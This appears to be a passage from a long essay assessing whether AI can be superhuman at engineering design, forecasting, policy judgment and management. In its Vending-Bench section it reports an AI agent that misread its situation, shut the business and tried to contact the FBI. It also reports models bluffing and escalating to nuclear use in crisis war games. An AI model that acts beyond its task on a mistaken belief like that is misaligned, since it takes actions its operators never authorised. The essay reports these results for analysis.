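Chip designs are harder to check than software because manufacturing a chip is slow and expensive. Engineers rely on simulations and estimates until late in the process, which leaves more room to dispute whose design is best.

The best-known argument is about chip floor plans, which set the positions of large blocks such as memories. These positions affect a chip's speed, size and power use. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their system could produce a floor plan in under six hours that was at least as good as one by human engineers, who might need months. Google has used the system for several generations of its TPUs.

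Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, later rebuilt the method from the published description. They found that older search methods and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that the rebuilt version had left out a step that made the system effective, training on earlier chips, and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated Google's paper and did not retract it.

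Both sides could be largely right. Google's use of the floor plans is good evidence that they work in real chips, but it doesn't show that they're the best available. If the critics' version left out an important part of Google's system, their results can't show how well the full system performs. The fairest human baseline is an engineer with the best commercial tools, and beating a floor plan made mostly by hand doesn't show that the system could beat that engineer. A contest on the same chips with equal computing power, run by somebody with no stake in the outcome, would be much more convincing.

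Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next TPUs. He gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much better the circuit is than the alternatives.

### Detectors on paper

Scientific instruments can be even more expensive to test. Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser beams that travel along arms kilometres long. Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a program to search for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors. The program started from a general layout with many adjustable parts and changed the settings step by step to improve the simulated sensitivity.

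In simulation, some of the designs were much better than the best existing plans for future detectors. For certain kinds of event, a detector could observe up to 50 times the volume of space. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, that means seeing about 3.7 times as far. Physicists had to work out afterwards why some of the strange layouts performed so well.

By this standard the designs are superhuman compared with those of the field's leading experts, though the researchers supplied the physics, the goals and practical limits such as laser power. Nobody has built one of these detectors, and a real one might be too sensitive to small misalignments or too hard to maintain. But the physics of light and mirrors is well understood, so the simulations deserve more confidence than, say, a simulation of a living cell.

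### Proteins that stick

Biologists can't yet simulate cells well enough to rely on the results, so they have to make a molecule and see what it does. For small proteins, this takes weeks. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins to attach to 15 target proteins. Many medicines work by attaching to a target.

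Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) attached to their targets, compared with a usual rate that Anthropic puts at 10–15%. The models found at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets. The best setup, in which Mythos Preview worked on one target at a time, had a success rate of 35%.

A higher success rate reduces the number of laboratory tests. If each design succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

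1 − (1 − p)^n

At a success rate of 10%, a laboratory needs 22 designs for a 90% chance of at least one success, and at 35% it needs six. These figures assume that the designs succeed or fail independently, which isn't true because some targets are much harder than others. Maltose-binding protein has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, and none of the 90 designs for it had a confirmed effect.

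How tightly a protein attaches matters too. Chemists describe this by the dissociation constant K, the concentration at which half the targets are occupied. At a concentration C, the occupied share is

C / (C + K)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a protein with a K of 1,000 nanomolar binds about 1% of its target molecules, while one with a K of 1 nanomolar binds 91%. Anthropic defines high affinity as a K below 10 nanomolar, and its models reached that threshold for at least six different targets.

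The strongest comparison with people comes from a competition to create designs that attach to a protein called RBX1. Mythos Preview's success rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants, and its top-ranked design attached more tightly than the winner out of 245. It outperformed the best entrant, but might not outperform the best designer in the world. Published results on well-studied targets may also have helped the models, so Anthropic included two targets from very recent competitions, and the models succeeded on both.

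People contributed a good deal. Anthropic's scientists wrote instructions of about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but gave no scientific guidance after that. The models also used specialised protein-design programs that other researchers had built. Anthropic points out that attaching to a target is only the first step towards a drug, and that small proteins like these aren't a standard kind of medicine.

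Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI models to design something more complicated, the complete genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. According to CAS, a chemical information service, the researchers built nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the researchers based their designs on, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses couldn't. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reports that some of the new viruses outperformed a well-studied strain in laboratory dishes.

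A Stanford team had already redesigned a genome of this kind in 2012, separating its overlapping genes and showing that it still worked, according to Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages*. Asimov Press considers the AI's genomes beyond what people could design by reasoning. That is probably true of human reasoning alone, but only about 5% of the AI's designs worked, and the researchers still had to test them in the laboratory to find out which ones did.

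### Who found the enzyme?

Biologists also look for useful molecules in nature. In September 2026, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Anthropic's agents had found one. CRISPR was first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria and later became a gene-editing tool, so a similar pattern could be important.

About 950 agents spent 21 hours examining more than 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and narrowed about 3,500 candidates down to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). The search used about 210 million tokens, or only around 1,000 per enzyme, so the agents can't have studied most of them closely. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. Biologists already knew the enzyme. The claimed discovery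 is its arrangement with the repeats and a neighbouring gene, an arrangement Anthropic calls ART.

Nobody yet knows what ART does. Human scientists did the laboratory work, and other scientists have not reviewed the results. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* quotes Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, calling the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

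A few days later, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed Anthropic's account. He said in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, reports that the team had studied the system for four years and had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three. Mestre worries that the team's unpublished findings were used to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists had no access to that input.

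In Anthropic's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats in the raw DNA. The transcripts are good evidence of what happened during the search, but they can't show what Claude picked up in training. Independent access to the training data could help settle that. The Copenhagen group hasn't published its findings, so outsiders can't compare the two discoveries.

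If Mestre is right about the match, people found ART first, and Claude wasn't better than the best human experts at recognising it. Claude may still have been far faster, since Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months for the same search. Spotting a system takes much less time than studying it, so the 21 hours can't fairly be compared with Copenhagen's four years.

### Rockets and bridges

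There is much less evidence about mechanical and civil engineering. In RocketBench, a 2025 test by Toby Simonds, language models used a simulator to design rockets that would reach a set height or land at a set place. The models knew a lot of engineering but made poor use of the simulator's feedback, and their designs stopped improving before they matched a human expert's. Simonds then trained a small model with the simulator's scores as verifiable rewards, and it beat both the larger models and the experts. The larger models are now old and the results come from simulation, but the improvement suggests that lack of practice was a bigger problem than lack of ability.

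Civil engineering tests tend to cover small parts of the job. DrafterBench, also from 2025, has 1,920 tasks on revising technical drawings. A model that got full marks could save an engineering office a lot of time but might still be unable to design a good bridge.

Software can already calculate whether a bridge would carry a given load, so an AI could generate many designs and check each one to find a lighter or cheaper bridge. The calculation is only as good as its assumptions about soil, traffic and the quality of construction. Some mistakes take decades to appear, and engineers can't build hundreds of bridges to find the few that work. An AI could reduce the risk by staying close to proven designs, but that would limit how far it could surpass people.

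### How hard is a Dyson sphere?

The difficulty of building things may also limit what far more capable systems could achieve. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a huge population of superhuman agents to develop technologies such as spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, perhaps within a year or two. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho accept that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But they object that such forecasts rarely consider how difficult the technologies are, even though the same engineers would need much longer to develop a nuclear weapon than an axe.

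They propose more "exploratory engineering", which means working out from known science how somebody could build a future technology. In their version, a researcher defines a technology precisely, states some assumptions about AI (such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control), and then estimates how long development would take or what it would need. The only public example they know of is Damon Binder's work on energy. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

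Denain and Ho's best historical example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space. His equation gives a rocket's change in speed as

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ is its mass without. To escape from the Earth, a rocket needs about 11.2 kilometres a second, even ignoring air resistance. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4, so the fuelled rocket must weigh around 13 times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but possible. Gunpowder gives only about 1, and the ratio would have to be around 73,000.

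The first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's calculation. He had shown what was possible but not when it would happen, and the third step of Denain and Ho's method requires predicting when. They admit that they chose successful examples and that a list of failures might look much worse.

Denain and Ho argue that forecasters can start with something easier to imagine than a superintelligence, such as a billion AIs that each match the top human experts. This is their answer to some critics who doubt that anyone can predict what a superintelligence would do. If the billion AIs could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, smarter ones still might, but the people who disagree would then know which extra ability they were arguing about.

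### Can simulation replace building?

A common reply to arguments like Denain and Ho's is that a superhuman designer would need far fewer physical tests, because it could reject most bad designs in simulation. The protein results support this, and a simple formula shows how far it could go. Suppose a share b of candidate designs would work. A simulator approves a share s of the good ones and, by mistake, a share f of the bad ones. The share of approved designs that really work is

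s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

If one design in 1,000 works, engineers without a simulator have to build 1,000 on average to find it. With a simulator that approves 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones, they need to build about 57. If the simulator approves only 0.5% of bad designs, they need to build between six and seven, and at 0.05% they need fewer than two. Each improvement saves fewer builds than the last, because they always have to build at least one.

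Searching through millions of designs can also make a simulator less reliable, because every simulator overrates some designs and a program looking for the highest score will tend to find those. Google tested AlphaEvolve's data-centre rule on data it hadn't used in the search, and measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. That was possible because Google had detailed records of how its data centres behave. Nobody has such records for a new kind of machine, so the first simulations of it will need real experiments to correct them.

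Better simulation may not keep up with more ambitious designs either. CAS reports that, as genomes get longer, the number of designs researchers must build and test grows much faster than the resources needed to model them. Once a design works, mass production adds further delays. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses factory construction times and the supply of components to estimate how many robots the world could produce. A better robot design might need fewer scarce parts, but building the factories would still take time.

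## Could an AI be superhuman at judging policy?

A government can't throw away a failed reform and try another the same day, as an engineer can with a design. Judging a policy also combines several tasks. A city council considering a charge for driving into the centre has to forecast how traffic will change over the next few years and estimate how much of that change the charge would cause. It has to weigh cleaner air against the cost to people who can't get to work by bus. Then it has to decide without knowing how drivers, shopkeepers and voters will react, while all of them watch what it does.

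Anyone can score the traffic forecast later by counting cars, but there is no similar way to score the weighing of interests, because two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much clean air is worth. Estimating the effect of the charge and choosing under uncertainty are harder to score than the forecast but easier than the weighing of interests.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

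(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance that traffic will fall by a tenth scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (The Good Judgment Project used an older version that doubles all these numbers.)

If the event's true chance is q, the forecaster's expected score is

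q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error. It is zero when p equals q, so forecasters do best by giving their honest estimate. The term q(1 − q) is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.21.

### Level with the superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It generates some questions from databases on subjects such as stock prices and armed conflicts, and takes others from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that superforecasters were ahead of every model in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 after adjusting for question difficulty. Its later *LLMs Are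 Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

They seem to have caught up by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. On questions from prediction platforms, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI had done before. In preliminary results on database questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters. Those questions probably suit machines better because they depend heavily on looking up data and working out how often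 something has happened before.

The human baseline is the weakest part of this comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the newest models have answered different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for this on market questions by comparing each forecast's error with the market's. The adjustment is fair only if the markets were about as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

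Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises other objections in *Not So Fast*. It says the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but research shows that teams do better than individuals. ForecastBench captures some of that benefit by taking the median of the superforecasters' answers, though a median can't correct a mistake that a colleague would have pointed out.

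Good Judgment also suspects that the best systems may be copying market prices, since an earlier model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* gives some support for this. It tested leading methods on 400 past ForecastBench questions, and only its own method did significantly better than a simple baseline that used the crowd's estimate or, for database questions, historical patterns. But copying can't easily explain Cassi's rank on market questions, because the superforecasters had beaten the market prices in 2024, and a system that only copied prices would have scored the same as the market.

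### Bots against professionals

Live contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best bots. The members of each team forecast separately, and Metaculus combines their forecasts. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' answers.

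| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The scores are logarithmic, so −20 means the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent.

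Individual people have kept more of their lead. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros. By these results, the best bots combined are about as good as the best people combined, but no single bot is yet better than the best individual forecaster.

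On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to both people and machines, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. AIs also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

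One win is weak evidence of who forecasts best. A Cup has only about fifty questions, and the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part. In Metaculus's spring test, the top Pro's average score after 99 questions was uncertain by more than 6 points in either direction, which is more than the gap of less than 5 points between first and ninth place. The Cup's human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Three AIs finishing in the top five is better evidence than the single win, and it fits the other results, which put the best AI systems close to top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

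### How close is the ceiling?

The AIs' draw with superforecasters doesn't settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right that trained people are already near the ceiling in geopolitical forecasting. Both groups may have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or AIs may go on to beat the superforecasters as they improve.

We can't tell these apart from the Brier score alone, because nobody knows the true chances. Ignoring the difficulty adjustment, a score of 0.081 would be about the best possible if every question had one outcome with a 91% chance. If the outcomes were already nearly certain to anyone with the right information, there would still be a lot of room to improve. The best test is whether AI systems keep improving now that they have caught up. The bots' gain from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is too small to count as evidence either way. Preliminary ForecastBench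 results suggest that AI systems can beat superforecasters on database questions, but those questions include many about economic and financial series, which aren't what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

Betting profits don't clearly show that there is plenty of room left for improvement. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, one of the startups, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That is nearly 16 doublings. A gambler who staked everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of doing as well. Prediction markets have millions of users, so a few people could get this rich by luck. FutureSearch, another startup, has made only 6% on $100,000 since June.

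Good Judgment points to a Financial Times test in which an AI only equalled the market at predicting American interest rates, while superforecasters have often beaten the market. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, superforecasters put its chance at 100%, while the AI was at one point below 90%. But a forecast of 90% would have scored 0.01, hardly worse than a perfect 0, and a forecast of 100% would have scored 1 if the cut hadn't come. We would need a longer record to show that the superforecasters' confidence reflected skill.

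Comparing forecasters on rare events takes far more data. Suppose a revolution has a 1% chance of happening in a given country in a given year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 3%. The first forecaster's expected advantage on the Brier score is only 0.0004, and it would take about 400 independent questions for that to be twice its standard error. Researchers could collect enough country-years to compare forecasts of coups, but there have been far too few wars between great powers to do the same.

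Distant events are also hard to test, in this case because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long. Hindustan Times quotes a forecaster at the startup Mantic who thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. People have little track record at that range either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions answered in 2022 and settled by mid-2025. The experts' extra knowledge gave them no clear advantage, though the two groups had exchanged arguments during the tournament. If extra knowledge helps so little over three years, an AI's broad knowledge may not help it much either.

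Researchers could avoid the wait by training a model only on old documents and asking it about events that have since happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes removing a model's knowledge of modern events as the ideal experiment. The experiment would need great care, because one stray reference to a later event could give away the answer.

### What would the charge change?

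A council considering a road charge needs to know what will happen if it introduces one. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional forecasts about a year ago and found them significantly less accurate than on ordinary questions. Experts at the Institute expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

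Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Imagine a country where half the cities have a growing crime problem. Of those cities, 80% hire more police, compared with 20% of the others. Hiring police lowers the chance of a rise in crime by 10 percentage points everywhere:

| | Chance of a rise without hiring | Chance of a rise with hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a growing problem | 60% | 50% |
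| Other cities | 20% | 10% |
| All the cities that made that choice | 28% | 42% |

A forecaster who knows only that a city has hired more police should predict more crime there than in a city that hasn't, because the cities that hire are mostly those that already had a crime problem. A mayor would therefore be wrong to treat this prediction as a reason not to hire police.

An AI could reduce the error by making separate forecasts for each kind of city. Ten yes-or-no facts about a city give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people to forecast, but a machine could do it easily. Astral Codex Ten says at least one company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also fails if the list leaves out an important fact. To check such forecasts, the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation,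 because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. However, a real economy doesn't follow rules that a computer can run, as the game does.

Randomised experiments provide real results against which to check an AI's predictions. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. A typical experiment shows people different messages and compares their answers afterwards. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond, and calculated the predicted effects from its answers. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, and GPT-4's predictions were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

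A model could get such a result if it had memorised published papers. The researchers therefore looked separately at unpublished experiments, whose results couldn't have been in the training data, and found a correlation of 0.90. This makes memorisation a poor explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, so newer ones may do better.

These experiments are very different from a road charge. Most measured what people said straight after reading something, and GPT-4 was less accurate on a further group of very large studies, some of which measured behaviour. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted sizes are right, and GPT-4 tended to exaggerate effects. If a model predicted double every true effect, the correlation would be 1, but a council that expected traffic to fall by 20% and got 10% might regret the scheme. Policies can also change what people do over several years, as when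 drivers move house or shops close, and short survey experiments don't capture that.

### Words a group can agree on

Once a council knows the likely effects, it still has to decide whose interests count for how much. A system from Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps groups with part of this. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. It works like this:

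1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. The members criticise it, and the system writes new drafts that take account of their criticisms.

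More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's about 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. The result was similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population. However, the mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to do well, so the trials don't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

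The main objection is that agreement isn't the same as good judgment. Five residents may agree to block a housing development when most of the harm falls on people who would have moved there. They may also agree on a statement because it is vague, or because they all believe the same false claim, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. Even within the group, a voting rule gives a mild preference much the same weight as a strong one. If a road charge saves four people £10 each and costs a fifth £200, four out of five may vote for it.

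Agreement has some value of its own. A council is more likely to keep a policy that residents accept. The researchers also found that successful statements gave weight to dissenting views as well as majority views. An AI could therefore become superhuman at finding terms a group will accept, and researchers could test this by comparing it with professional mediators. They have no comparable test of whether the terms are fair, because people disagree about what counts as fair.

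### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In a crisis, leaders have to act before the facts are clear, and their rivals interpret everything they do. In 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, studied how AI models behave in this position. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and an action. The two didn't have to match, and the actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

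The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes bluffed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached.

These results show how limited testing can mislead. An official who had tried GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have misjudged how it behaves under time pressure. But the games can't show how good the models' decisions were. Each model faced another model, so a threat that worked might have failed against a human leader. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game in which using a nuclear weapon harms no one. A different scoring system or set of options might have made them more cautious.

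A human baseline would help with some of this. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed in many details. But matching the experts is a doubtful standard, since nobody knows which of them would have handled a real crisis well. There have been very few nuclear crises, and none can be rerun to see how a different decision would have turned out.

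### Practising on the past

The shortage of feedback is the strongest reason to expect policy judgment to lag behind skills like programming. A minister may leave office before a school reform has any effect, and developers have hardly any verifiable rewards for training a model to make policy decisions.

AI forecasters can partly solve this problem by practising on past events. Developers can give a model only the information that was available before an election, score its forecast, change its instructions and try again, whereas a person can't forget the result. Hindustan Times describes startups doing this as often as they like on the same questions. Keeping later information out of the search results is difficult, but in principle a model can practise on more past events in a week than a person could follow in a lifetime.

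This kind of practice works much less well for judging policies than for predicting events, because history records what happened but not what would have happened under a different policy. Randomised trials fill some of that gap, but governments seldom run them on taxes or treaties.

The opposing argument is that much of what people call judgment is a substitute for research they don't have time to do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, reports that an AI can do in half an hour analysis that would take him a week. In one case, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If a minister relies on instinct only because nobody has time to read 300 studies, an AI that reads them all has less need for instinct.

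Cheap forecasts would also let governments compare many more options. A forecast from superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry comparing the effects of 50 versions of a reform on 20 outcomes would need 1,000 forecasts. At those prices, they would cost about $10 million from superforecasters or a few thousand dollars from FutureSearch.

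Better forecasting should therefore improve policy judgment where the main difficulty is gathering and combining known facts. The poor results on conditional questions suggest that it will help less where the difficulty is working out cause and effect. It also doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of drivers against those of people with asthma. If the Institute's new tests show that AI has closed the gap on conditional questions as well, there will be much less reason to expect permanent weakness.

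### Who gets to decide?

A council could accept that an AI judges road charges better than any councillor and still refuse to let it decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that whoever knows best is entitled to rule. A doctor may know better than her patient which operation would help, but she still needs his consent to operate. On this view, political authority comes from a procedure that citizens can reasonably accept, such as an election, and no level of accuracy can replace that procedure.

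Other philosophers, including Richard Arneson, think the best political system is the one with the best results. Anyone who agrees has more reason to give a superhuman judge some power. But they would need evidence that the judge produces better results, and so far there is good evidence only for short-range forecasts.

AI will probably gain influence as an adviser long before anyone gives it formal authority. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic has already worked for the British government. An official who can't check a forecast, and would look foolish if they ignored it and it came true, may end up following it every time. The official would still sign the decision, but the people who chose the system and wrote its questions would hold much of the power. A council could limit that power by publishing the forecasts and their questions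 before it votes, so that residents can challenge them and later compare the forecasts with what happened.

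## Could an AI be superhuman at running an organisation?

A firm gets feedback much sooner than a government. A café owner can see from the till each evening how the day went, but not which of her decisions made the difference. Her accounts show whether the business will survive. She sets goals, divides work among her staff, allocates money, checks that people did what they agreed to do and settles their quarrels. She also has to keep the café on course for months while small emergencies distract her.

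An AI's advantages help with some of these tasks much more than others. It can read every receipt and message, which helps it divide work, allocate money and follow up. Managing people takes social skills, and the evidence on whether AI has them is mixed. Keeping an organisation on course takes planning and lasting memory, which current models are weak at.

### A firm of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the best-known case for superhuman management in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and argues that its biggest advantage over human staff would be that it is digital. A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that works well together. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would all have the same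 goals, and a central model would learn from everything they saw.

As a rough calculation, suppose each manager supervises eight people, so a firm with 200,000 employees needs about six levels of management. If each level passes on 90% of what the next one needs to know, 53% (0.9⁶) reaches the top. At 99% per level, 94% would. Patel expects AI copies to lose almost nothing, because they could exchange their internal representations instead of putting them into words.

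He also expects automated firms to evolve, because a firm made of software could copy everything that made it successful. A successful human firm can't reproduce itself this way because its culture depends on particular people. Since the chief executive's decisions affect the whole firm, it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for that role.

Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. Parts of it are also far from current technology. Today's models don't learn from ordinary use, so copies can share written notes but would need further training to merge what they have learned.

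### What the head office can't see

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, and that no central planner could collect it all. A barista may know that a regular customer is annoyed about the new cups, or that the delivery driver comes early on Fridays. Patel's central model could absorb far more of this than any human executive, but only if somebody records it, and employees have reasons to keep things from their boss. Hayek's objection is weaker for a fully automated firm than for one in which an AI manages people, because copies of the model would be there to notice these details themselves.

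Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for a firm of copies. In a chain of 1,000 shops, each human manager might have a 5% chance of making a serious pricing mistake. If the managers decide independently, about 50 shops will get it wrong, and the head office can spot them because the other 950 do better. If copies of one model run all the shops, there may be a 5% chance that every shop gets it wrong at once. The expected number of bad shops is the same, but the chain can survive 50 bad shops more easily than 1,000, and if every shop is wrong, it has no good ones for comparison. The chain could reduce this risk by using several different models, but it would lose some of the unity that Patel values.

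Somebody also has to answer for what the firm does. A court can fine or imprison a human director, and the owners can dismiss her, but neither threat would do much to deter a program. Patel himself expects the owners' position to get worse, because the AI running the firm would have complete information about it and the shareholders would have almost none. He thinks profits and losses would still test the firm's decisions against reality, but that check is slow, and a firm can make money for years by doing things its owners would have forbidden.

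### A year with a vending machine

Researchers have started testing AI managers on very small businesses. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), the founders of Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in business, had models run a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid a daily fee of $2. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. Another AI model wrote the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculated sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the variety on offer. The score was the model's net worth after up to 2,000 messages.

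Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average and o3-mini with $907. The human baseline, a single person who played for five hours with no prior knowledge of the task, finished with $844. That person got through only 67 simulated days and made about $5.10 a day, whereas o3-mini kept selling for 86 days on average and made at most $4.70 a day. Measured by daily earnings, only Sonnet did better than the human.

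Some runs failed in strange ways that the averages don't show. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. It assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because it misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and it rarely recovered afterwards. These failures had no clear connection to when a model's working memory filled up.

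The second version is harder. It lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. In September 2026 the top of the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* looked like this:

| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
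| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 on the test, according to Epoch AI's short description, *Vending-Bench 2*. The best model makes about a quarter of that. Nobody actually achieved the $63,000 score, but the estimate suggests that current models are still far from superhuman compared with a skilled player, even though an older model beat a beginner.

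Newer models aren't always better at this. Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, suggests that it reasoned too much. On its highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. This filled its working memory more often, and each time the harness compressed the older material, so the model may have lost details it needed. It did much better on a lower setting, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

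### Cheating for profit

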